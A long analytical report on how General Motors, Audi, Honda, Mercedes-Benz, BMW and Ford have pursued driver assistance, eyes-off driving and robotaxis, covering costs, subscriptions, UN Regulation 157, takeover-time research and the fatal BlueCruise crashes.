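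California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, less than 11 weeks after the company won permission to operate across the city. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide. Its chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

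Cruise paid $500,000 in that case, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is roughly what Cruise lost every seven hours, on average, in 2023, and far less than GM lost because of the permits being withdrawn.

### Why GM stopped

Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston in 2024 with safety drivers, but it never again carried passengers without them. GM shelved the Origin that July. On 10 December it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

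Popa (2026) calls Cruise a "$10 billion robotaxi division" in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*. GM had spent roughly that amount on Cruise since 2016.

Barra gave Fortune two further reasons. Cruise was "a generation behind on technology" and would have needed a large investment to catch up. GM also doesn't run taxi or bus fleets, so a robotaxi service was outside its core business. She said she would probably buy Cruise again, given what GM knew in 2016. That is hard to reconcile with her second reason, because GM wasn't a taxi company in 2016 either.

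### How Super Cruise keeps drivers watching

GM launched Super Cruise in 2017 on a Cadillac saloon. It works only on roads that GM has mapped in advance, which at first were just motorways. The car combines the map with satellite positioning, cameras and radar to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and newer versions can also change lanes.

A small camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes, and further warnings follow. If the driver ignores them all, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

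St. John and Householder (2026) report in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* that more than 20 GM models now offer the system. They give its network in the United States and Canada as "over 630,000 roads", presumably meaning miles of road. Chilton (2026) reports in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* that owners have driven more than 1.2 billion miles with the system.

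GM has even advertised a perfect record, according to *GM Says Super Cruise Has 500,000+ Users—And Zero Crashes* (Dnistran, 2025). That must refer only to crashes GM blames on the system. At the national average, human drivers would have about 2,250 police-reported crashes over 1.2 billion miles. Motorways are safer than other roads, but over that distance other drivers would surely have hit some of these cars. Drivers were also supervising the system, on roads GM chose, so we can't infer from these miles how it would perform without a driver.

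### What Super Cruise earns

GM had more than 620,000 Super Cruise subscribers at the end of 2025, 80% more than a year earlier, according to InsideEVs (2026). It expects more than 850,000 by the end of 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *GM and Tesla Report Growing Demand for Connected-Car Subscription* (2026). That would be an increase of about 37%.

Many of these subscribers have not chosen to subscribe, because GM includes three years of Super Cruise in the price of an equipped car and counts those owners as subscribers. When the three years end, 30% to 40% of them pay to continue. That rate comes from a fairly small group, because the owners reaching that point now bought their cars around 2023, when a chip shortage was still limiting how many cars GM could equip.

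GM reports revenue from Super Cruise together with that from OnStar, its service for emergency calls, navigation and internet access. The two brought in $800 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20%, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *通用汽車 (GM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). GM expects more than $3 billion for the year.

GM also had $6.3 billion of deferred revenue, almost 50% more than a year before. This is money for services it has sold but not yet provided. If a buyer pays for three years of Super Cruise as part of the car's price, GM counts one thirty-sixth of that money as revenue each month and keeps the rest as deferred. The increase is therefore evidence that GM is selling more cars with services included, but not that owners will pay to renew them.

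Most of the $3 billion has little to do with driving. GM had 11 million OnStar subscribers in October 2025, and only about 5% of them had Super Cruise. Dnistran reports that GM expected Super Cruise to bring in $200 million that year. Super Cruise revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 70% higher than a year earlier. The table assumes that this growth lasts all year, and applies the gross margin of about 70% that GM gave for its software and services in Statementdog's *通用汽車 (GM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

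| | Amount |
|---|---|
| GM's spending on Cruise, 2016 to 2024 | About $10 billion |
| Yearly saving from ending robotaxi work | Over $1 billion |
| Super Cruise revenue, 2025 (GM's forecast) | $200 million |
| Super Cruise revenue, 2026 (estimate) | $340 million |
| Gross profit on that revenue (estimate) | About $240 million |

Super Cruise's gross profit would be less than a quarter of what GM saves each year by not developing robotaxis. Gross profit does not subtract the cost of developing Super Cruise, which GM does not publish.

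In 2025 GM received about $415 per subscriber, roughly a third of the $1,188 a year that Tesla charges in America. At that rate and margin, GM would need about 3.4 million subscribers to cover a development budget of $1 billion. If it added 230,000 a year, as it plans to in 2026, that would take about 11 years. If its subscriber count kept growing by 37% a year, it would take four or five.

GM is trying to speed this up. Super Cruise will be standard on the more expensive versions of its new Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups, which reach dealers in December 2026, and optional on most others. GM expects this to put the system in another 160,000 vehicles. Some of these buyers will get Super Cruise only because it came with the truck, and they may be less likely to renew than buyers who chose it.

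The bank UBS expects revenue from GM's wider digital business to triple to $9.6 billion by 2036, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). That is growth of about 12% a year, slower than the current rate.

The case that driver assistance pays for its own development is weaker for GM than for Tesla. GM sells far more cars in America, but Tesla has about twice as many paying users and charges them more. Super Cruise is a reasonable business, but sales of pickups and SUVs still fund most of GM's work on autonomy.

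### Eyes off on the motorway in 2028

GM plans to sell eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. Drivers will be able to read or watch a film while the car drives itself on the motorway. Several other carmakers are aiming for the same year.

The Escalade IQ is expensive and sells in small numbers, so GM's wider plan matters more. On 21 October 2026, GM said it would "quickly roll out this platform" to its best-selling petrol SUVs and pickups, three-row crossovers and next electric cars. GM sells more than 42% of full-size pickups in America, and few newcomers could offer a new feature to so many buyers. But it set no date for any of these models (EconoTimes, 2026), and it had only begun testing on a track.

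The new system adds lidar to the cameras and radar of Super Cruise. It also relies on a central computer that GM is designing in-house to take over functions that suppliers' separate units handle today. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, told Reuters that controlling the software across the whole car lets carmakers do things they couldn't do when suppliers controlled it. GM is therefore attempting the change of architecture that Henderson and Clark found difficult for established firms, while also introducing a new driving system.

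GM cannot turn cars already on the road with Super Cruise into eyes-off cars through a software update, because they have neither the lidar nor the new computer. Tesla has the same problem with its older cars, but GM, unlike Tesla, never promised its customers that a software update would be enough.

GM is studying the handover problem in a simulator near Detroit. Hundreds of volunteers have sat in a real car surrounded by screens while researchers recorded their eye movements, heart rate and sweating. Some play Candy Crush on a phone, because it absorbs them enough to make the return to driving a fair test. The researchers then measure how long each person takes to regain full control. They also want drivers to leave the car in control when it is driving well.

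GM has not published the results. If some of its customers needed 17 seconds, as people did in the experiments that worried Google, a car at 70 miles an hour would travel a third of a mile before they were ready to take over. The system would have to drive safely for that distance, or stop by itself if nobody responded.

People in the industry disagree about whether customers want eyes-off driving. Some executives told Reuters that passing control back and forth between car and driver raises difficult questions of safety and liability, and that the feature might not interest enough buyers. Sam Abuelsamid of the research firm Telemetry thinks people become willing to pay once they can take their eyes off the road, because that gives them back their time. Most owners stop paying for Super Cruise, which they still have to supervise, and this gives his view some support.

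GM also needs approval state by state. In California it will have to apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise in 2023 and, in November 2026, banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where GM wants to begin.

### What Cruise left behind

Barra says that much of Cruise's technology carried over and that much of its team now works on cars for private owners. GM announced in 2025 that it was using Cruise's simulation system and AI models, which were trained on 5 million driverless miles. However, GM cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff in February 2025.

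The simulation system is probably the most useful part, because engineers can use it to test rare events in any car. The driving data fit the new project less well, because Cruise collected them at low speeds on city streets with different sensors, whereas GM is starting on motorways. The data will become more relevant if GM moves into cities, but they will be several years old by then.

GM is using work from a driverless project to improve its driver assistance, which reverses the usual order of the staged route. If the Escalade IQ succeeds, its success will be partly due to the direct route.

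### Will private cars become robotaxis?

In June 2026 Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme, told Business Insider that GM's private cars would eventually be able to work as robotaxis. "Ultimately, the two converge," he said. Popa says GM will start on motorways and add roads until its cars can drive everywhere a robotaxi fleet does. GM also hopes that owners will one day send their cars out alone on errands.

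Three months later, Barra stressed the "significant differences" between robotaxis and private cars. The two statements are compatible if Anderson was talking about the technology and Barra was talking about the business. GM could build a car that can carry passengers without a driver and let another company run the taxi service.

Anderson's argument is mostly about expanding where the car can drive, which does not remove the need for a driver. An eyes-off car that could drive on every street in America would still be at Level 3 if it relied on someone inside to take over. To drive with nobody inside, it would have to handle every fault and collision by itself, including the kind of situation that Cruise's software misjudged in 2023. Since then, GM has had no driverless service in which to practise this.

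### Whose failure was it?

Cruise's failure is weak evidence against the direct route. Waymo took the same route in the same city, under the same regulators, and by October 2023 had driven only about 2 million more driverless miles than Cruise. Waymo now drives 50 million every quarter. Cruise's failure does confirm that the route is expensive and that a company can spend $10 billion on it without building a lasting business.

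The case against Cruise's management is stronger. A software recall could address the car's mistake, but the company's conduct afterwards destroyed the regulators' trust. GM had reason to know better, because in 2015 it paid $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed a deadly fault in its ignition switches. Barra told Fortune that GM had learned from that crisis, but Cruise evidently hadn't, even though she chaired its board. This weakens the argument that carmakers' experience with regulators gives them an advantage, at least when they keep their robotaxi business separate.

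Management alone doesn't explain why GM gave up 14 months later. GM was also carrying a much larger loss for its size than Alphabet, Waymo's parent. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, equal to more than a fifth of GM's adjusted operating profit of $12.4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss of the Alphabet division that contains Waymo was about 5% of Alphabet's profit.

GM could still have afforded to keep funding Cruise. Less than two months after the collision, it announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its own shares, about as much as it spent on Cruise in eight years. It bought back another $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Since mid-2025 it has also recorded $10.9 billion in charges for scaling back its electric-car business, yet Barra still calls electric cars the "end game". GM will evidently tolerate large losses on a new kind of car, but it was unwilling to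 keep funding Cruise, which was a new kind of business.

That unwillingness probably mattered more than the collision. If Cruise was a generation behind, as Barra says, GM would have had to decide whether to pay to catch up even without the collision. Other carmakers can choose differently, as Hyundai did when it kept funding Motional, which opened its driverless service in Las Vegas almost two years after GM gave up on robotaxis.

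## Mercedes-Benz, Audi, BMW and Honda: eyes-off driving as the middle step

General Motors wants to sell eyes-off driving in 2028 as a stage between Super Cruise and a car that needs no driver. An eyes-off system gives a carmaker something more valuable to sell than hands-free driving while its engineers work on removing the driver. Four other established carmakers have already tried this. Audi announced a system but never released it, while Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW released theirs but later dropped them. In October 2026, St. John and Householder found no passenger car in production with eyes-off driving, although China has begun to issue permits for it.

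### Audi waits for a rule

Audi introduced a new A8 saloon in July 2017 with Traffic Jam Pilot as its main attraction. The system was meant to drive in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It used lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and a front camera, according to Jenkins's *Audi’s New Self-Driving A8 Is Perfect for Dealing With Traffic Jams* (2017). Germany had just changed its law to let drivers hand control to a car, and the system worked in a press test that year, according to SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship*.

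The German law let people use such a system, but Europe had no technical rules for approving one. Audi had already decided not to offer its system in the United States, citing differing state and federal rules, infrastructure and "customer training" (Jalopnik's *Audi Bails On 'Traffic Jam Pilot' Driver Assist For Us Americans*). In May 2020 Audi said it could not get the function approved anywhere in the world (Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy*, 2020). Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, Audi's head of technical development, added that the A8 was by then too far into its life to be worth changing, according to Motor Authority.

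The United Nations adopted the missing rules on 24 June 2020, about six weeks after that statement. Audi had designed its flagship around an approval that came three years too late. An established carmaker's experience with regulators should help it avoid this kind of mistake.

### The three that reached customers

Japan moved faster: its amended Road Vehicle Act took effect in April 2020, and Honda won approval for its own Traffic Jam Pilot that November. In March 2021 Honda began leasing 100 Legend saloons with the system, at a list price of 11 million yen, or about $100,000 (Honda, 2021). In an expressway jam, the driver could watch television on the navigation screen. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the alarms grew louder and the seat belt vibrated. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed, moved to the hard shoulder where there was one, and stopped.

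Honda had simulated about 10 million situations and driven test cars 800,000 miles on expressways. At the American average, human drivers would have only one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so the test miles were too few to show on their own that the system was safe. Honda did not sell the cars outright and let only selected dealers service them, which suggests an extended trial more than a product. Honda stopped making the Legend about a year later.

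Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 for use at up to 60 km/h. The S-Class saloon that offered it cost at least €126,830, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. In late 2023, Drive Pilot became the first eyes-off system on sale in America, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

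A year later the German authority approved a version for 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz promised in *Approved* (2024) to give it to existing owners for free, with no new parts. This supports the staged route, because the company improved cars it had already sold. But the faster version worked only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle, according to aeemobility's *Mercedes-Benz*. German lorries may drive at only 80 km/h, so an owner who wanted to read would often have had to follow one at that speed.

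BMW began fitting Personal Pilot L3 to its 7 Series in March 2024. It was the first Level 3 system that worked in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. BMW was already selling a hands-free system that worked at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of Personal Pilot L3, so the more advanced L3 system was useful for a much smaller part of a journey.

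| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top speed** | 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | 60 km/h |
| **Roads** | Congested Japanese expressways | German motorways; some freeways in California and Nevada | German motorways |
| **Conditions** | Not in bad weather | Reportedly not in rain or at night | Not in rain, roadworks or below 3°C |
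| **Price** | Whole car listed at ¥11 million, lease only | From €5,950 | €6,000, later €5,110 |
| **Cars** | 100 | Not published | Not published |
| **Status** | Ended with the Legend | Dropped from the S-Class in January 2026 | Dropped from the 7 Series in spring 2026 |

The missing sales figures for Drive Pilot are probably small. Consumer Reports puts S-Class sales at about 6,500 in the year before the car's facelift, apparently in the United States alone. Even if all of those buyers had chosen Drive Pilot, they would only have matched the number of Super Cruise subscribers GM added about every nine days in 2025.

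### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew

Both companies have confirmed the withdrawals. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered how much the system was worth to customers and how hard it was to certify in America, where rules differ by state. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that too few buyers found the system attractive with all its restrictions. EVMagz expected the electric EQS, the other model with Drive Pilot, to lose it later in 2026.

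BMW confirmed its decision in March 2026. Joachim Post, its head of development, said demand was "not at a stage where we could be profitable", according to BMWBlog. He did not rule out returning to eyes-off driving once BMW had a business model for it.

The prices make this easy to believe. Drive Pilot's price of €5,950 is €5,000 without German sales tax. Even if the hardware had cost nothing, Mercedes-Benz would have needed 200,000 buyers a year to raise €1 billion annually, about the development budget assumed earlier for either route.

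It was also poor value for many owners. Someone who spends ten minutes of every working day in motorway traffic slow enough for the system would use it for 110 hours over three years, at 220 working days a year. Each hour of eyes-off driving would then cost €54, and more if rain and darkness reduced the hours of use. BMW's newest Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3, an electric SUV, and can stop at red lights and set off again on green. The driver has to keep watching the road but can use the system for far more of the journey.

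TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) acknowledges that narrow limits and a high price kept BMW's system a novelty, but also says BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The rules Audi had been waiting for took effect in January 2021 as UN Regulation 157, which now has 57 parties, according to UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The United States is not one of them. The regulation applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. On these roads, the driving system has to deal with every situation, including its own failures, and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

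Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a driver can watch a film but not sleep, because the car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car cannot confirm at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after at most another 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. It also asks the driver to take over if they unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second.

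When the car signals the driver to take over, any film on its built-in screen stops at once. Within four seconds the warning must get stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The car keeps driving and, unless it has a severe fault, must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its own emergency stop. A recorder logs the request and any response, which helps establish afterwards whether the car or the person was driving.

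The first version of the regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h. Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the rules had taken effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The UN's vehicle forum agreed in June 2022, and the higher limit has applied since January 2023. Above 60 km/h, a car must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, so that it doesn't have to stop in the fast lane.

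The table shows why the task is harder at higher speeds. In each case, the driver is assumed never to respond, and the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for such a stop.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | About 350 m |
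| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 520 m |

At 130 km/h, the car may have to drive half a kilometre with nobody watching the road before the driver takes over. If the driver needs to take over for a motorway exit, the system can use the map to alert them early. It can't give early warning of a mattress falling off a van, so it has to brake or steer round the mattress without the driver's help.

The UN rules go further than the SAE definition of Level 3, which leaves the final fallback to the person. A carmaker that meets them at motorway speed has already built much of what a driverless car needs on the same roads. This supports the engineering claim behind the staged route and also explains the cost.

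### Two sets of brakes and one responsible company

In a hands-free car, the driver is the backup if the power steering or brake assistance fails, because they can still turn the wheel and push the pedal. An eyes-off car has no such backup for at least ten seconds, so Mercedes-Benz built the steering, brakes and electrical supply of Drive Pilot in duplicate. It also fitted more than 35 sensors, including lidar, which it considered essential at Level 3 and above.

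The carmaker also takes on more of the legal risk. At Level 2, BMW tells owners that the driver is always responsible. The jury in the Key Largo case still held Tesla one-third responsible. A company that had told the driver he could look away would have found it much harder to blame him for the rest. Crashes at higher speeds can also do more damage, since a car has almost five times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h.

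### How long drivers take to come back

Waymo's 2015 post reported that some people took 17 seconds to regain control and also cited a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely.

The longer figure comes from *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), which NHTSA published that August. The same Virginia institute ran the study, and an employee of Google's self-driving project and one from GM helped write it. Volunteers rode in prototypes on closed test tracks with other vehicles around them and a tablet computer to distract them. In the first experiment, researchers tried different alerts in a Level 2 Chevrolet. The second compared how two-second prompts, seven-second prompts and no prompts affected whether distracted drivers watched the road. In the third,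 volunteers had to take over from a Level 3 Lexus after either an urgent alert or one that built up in stages.

Alerts worked best when they included something besides a visual signal. The 17 seconds may be less alarming than it sounds, because an alert that builds up in stages gives people little reason to hurry at first. But under the UN rules, the car could already be braking to a stop by then.

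Most drivers take over much more quickly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review also calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were presumably professionals watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over. Much of the research uses simulators, and according to the review, times in real cars can differ substantially.

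A fast takeover is not always a good one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which people reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds, well beyond the UN's ten seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show that a takeover was safe, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

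Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, found in a simulator study of 32 people that the variety of tasks they did while the car drove itself, and how often they switched between them, also significantly affected how they took over. An owner who moves between email, a film and a meal may therefore behave differently from a volunteer with a single task.

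The drivers who are slowest to respond to a request to take over matter more to a carmaker than the average driver. If a million owners each got two requests a day, and one request in a thousand went unanswered for ten seconds, 2,000 cars a day would stop by themselves on motorways. A system with a few hundred users would have far fewer of these stops, so the early products provide little evidence about how well handover works on a large scale.

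### Were the first products a fair test?

People who still believe in eyes-off driving can reasonably argue that demand for it has not yet been properly tested. Customers turned down an expensive option on very expensive cars, and the option worked mostly in traffic jams and, in BMW's case, in only one country. Sam Abuelsamid's prediction that people will pay once they get their time back is about a more capable product that works for most of a long motorway journey.

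This explains the weak demand, but it makes the step look harder. UN rules have allowed eyes-off driving at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, so the law was no longer what held the companies back in Germany when BMW launched its system at 60 km/h 14 months later. Mercedes-Benz got to 95 km/h and hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade. Neither company was ready to sell the eyes-off system that customers might want.

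A firm on the staged route may also not need this step. Tesla went from supervised driving to robotaxis without selling an eyes-off car. It ran the robotaxis itself and could put its own staff in them, so it did not have to rely on a customer who wasn't watching the road to take over in time. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against the staged route as a whole than against the version the established carmakers preferred, in which private owners pay for every stage.

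Experience with regulators helped Honda and Mercedes-Benz win early approval for eyes-off driving. Honda's approval was the first in the world, and Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in Germany, California and Nevada. But neither company turned its approval into a lasting business.

### Aiming for 2028

Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that "a whole group of companies" was aiming to launch eyes-off systems for highway speeds around 2028. GM and Ford are among them. Mercedes-Benz is developing a version for up to 130 km/h, but according to heise online, it will almost certainly not appear in the current S-Class generation. BMW has given no date.

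Carmakers may also skip eyes-off driving and go straight to fully driverless cars. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must document their case for the system's safety, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and keep reporting on the system's performance once it is on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Mercedes-Benz is already testing a robotaxi based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

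Meanwhile, the industry is turning to Level 2 systems that perform almost like Level 3 (Huang, 2026, *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*). Mercedes-Benz has replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it developed with Nvidia and which can handle city traffic. For the CLA, a smaller saloon, the company planned to charge $3,950 for three years, according to ArenaEV. That is about $1,317 a year, slightly more than the $1,188 Tesla charges for a system that does a similar job.

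Such systems can earn money and collect recordings on ordinary streets, which an eyes-off system confined to motorway jams could not. They also leave the driver responsible while giving the driver less and less to do, a combination that led Google's volunteers to stop watching the road. To keep drivers attentive, BMW put a camera below the mirror in the iX3, and the car will not set off at a green light if the driver is looking elsewhere.

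Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it will build on MB.Drive Assist Pro to reach Levels 3 and 4, and that the main addition for Level 3 will be fully duplicated steering, brakes and power. A software update can't add this hardware, so current buyers will help pay for the development of eyes-off driving but will need another car to use it.

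## Ford: closing Argo AI and selling BlueCruise

In October 2022, two years before General Motors stopped funding Cruise, Ford closed its robotaxi developer, Argo AI, because it expected driver assistance to make money sooner. Ford has since sold BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system, in large numbers, which makes the company a good test of what a carmaker gains from driver assistance while driverless operation is still far off. Two fatal crashes in 2024 also led federal investigators to examine, almost second by second, how the system and its drivers failed.

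### Why Ford closed Argo AI

In 2016, Ford promised to put a driverless car with no steering wheel into commercial service by 2021. In February 2017, it committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up whose founders had worked on self-driving at Google and Uber. Volkswagen invested later, and by 2022 each carmaker owned about 39% of Argo. That May, Argo began running cars in parts of Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, though only its employees could ride in them.

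Argo closed five months later. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford would spend the money on its own Level 2 and Level 3 systems. AutoInformed reports that Argo's failure to attract new investors forced the decision.

Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion. This was the main reason for its net loss of $827 million in a quarter when its adjusted operating profit was $1.8 billion. Argo was also competing with electric cars for Ford's money. An article from CUNY's journalism school (2022) connected the closure to Farley's plan to build 2 million electric cars a year by 2026. That plan has also disappointed, and Ford now hopes a cheap pickup called the Fathom will revive its electric-car business.

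Farley was right about profit. Four years later, Waymo still loses a great deal of money, though it has about 4,000 driverless cars on the road. His remark about not having to create the technology matters more here, because if Ford can buy a driverless system when one is ready, it can profit from its factories and dealers even if BlueCruise never becomes driverless. This outcome would support the business claim but not the engineering claim, and it depends on several firms having such a system to sell.

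### A billion miles and an unknown income

BlueCruise went on sale in 2021. By the end of 2025, Ford had put it in 1.22 million vehicles worldwide, more than half a million of them that year (Mixon, 2026, *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*). Drivers passed 1 billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026 (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

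They covered 264 million of those miles in 2025, according to Carscoops. Ford doesn't give the total hours, but owners of its F-150 pickup used BlueCruise for 1.6 million hours over 118 million miles, an average of 74 miles an hour. The average in California was about 62 miles an hour. At speeds between those two, the 264 million miles would have taken around 4 million hours.

That mileage averages only about 270 miles per vehicle, based on an average of nearly 1 million equipped vehicles on the road during the year. The true figure is higher, because the mileage covers only American owners who agreed to share their data, while the vehicle count is global. But even three times 270 miles would be less than a tenth of a typical year's driving.

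Mixon does not say how many owners pay. After a three-month trial, BlueCruise costs $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 for permanent access. If 30% of owners paid the annual price, roughly the share of GM customers who renew Super Cruise, Ford would receive about $180 million a year, less than a fifth of the $1 billion development budget assumed earlier. Ford would need about 2 million subscribers to cover the whole budget.

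### Two crashes eight days apart

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving hands-free along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 75 miles an hour. A Honda had stopped in the same lane, possibly because its driver had been drinking. The car ahead of the Ford swerved round the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda without braking and killed the Honda's driver.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars died. The Mach-E was going 72 miles an hour through roadworks where the limit was 45. Its driver had been drinking, and prosecutors charged her with homicide. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

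The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, reported in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that Ford had deliberately designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 miles an hour. Radar can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars braking on a motorway for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 miles an hour.

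Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars but did not engage in either. It requires high-confidence detection from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the car detected the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, about 42 feet away, but the confidence level was still too low to trigger braking. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car at night and at such speeds.

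Urmson described this weakness in 2015, when he said that driver assistance cannot brake when it is unsure whether something is in the way. Ford could let BlueCruise ignore stationary objects because the driver was supposed to be watching for them. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so engineers would have to replace this part of BlueCruise rather than gradually improve it.

### What the drivers were looking at

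BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to check where the driver is looking, and first warns the driver after they have looked away for five seconds. At 75 miles an hour, the car covers about 550 feet in that time.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the central screen. Each glance at the road restarted the five-second count, so the system treated him as attentive. Drivers typically need a few seconds to take over, but his glances at the road totaled one second. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, despite two warnings.

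The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking straight ahead. A camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The cars could send data to Ford, but the data did not show whether the airbags had gone off. Ford had reported 35 driver-assistance incidents to NHTSA by the end of 2025, compared with Tesla's 2,439. Tesla's customers probably use their system far more, but Tesla also learned of most of its crashes directly from the cars.

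BlueCruise's safety record is hard to judge. The three deaths are well below the 11 or so that would occur over 1 billion miles at the national average, but that average covers all roads, and motorways are safer than other roads. Ford also may not know of every fatal crash.

### What the investigators want changed

The NTSB blamed both drivers, but also found they had relied too much on the automation. It asked Ford to make new cars warn drivers who keep glancing away, detect when they are looking at a phone, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving and limit speeding more strictly. Drivers could set the car to go 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, even with the cruise control that reads speed limits. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and crash recording from every carmaker.

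Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

NHTSA, which can order a recall, began investigating in April 2024 and moved in January 2025 to a more detailed engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then it knew of four collisions in which a Mach-E using BlueCruise had hit something stopped or slow-moving, including the two fatal ones. It had also collected 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, from a wider range of Fords. Many of the owners were surprised when their cars did not slow for a vehicle ahead, and had to brake hard themselves. NHTSA asked Ford for further information in June 2025 (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025) and was still investigating in spring 2026, according to ArcaMax.

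### Emergency braking prevents crashes, but steering assistance may not

Two crashes cannot show whether driver assistance makes driving safer overall. In 2024, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had Level 2 systems with rates for similar cars that had only crash-prevention features such as emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates.

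The Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance institute's sister organisation, studied insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing evidence of a benefit either. Claims are useful because they include crashes that are not reported to the police, but they do not show whether the system was on during the crash. Neither manufacturer's system in these studies was hands-free.

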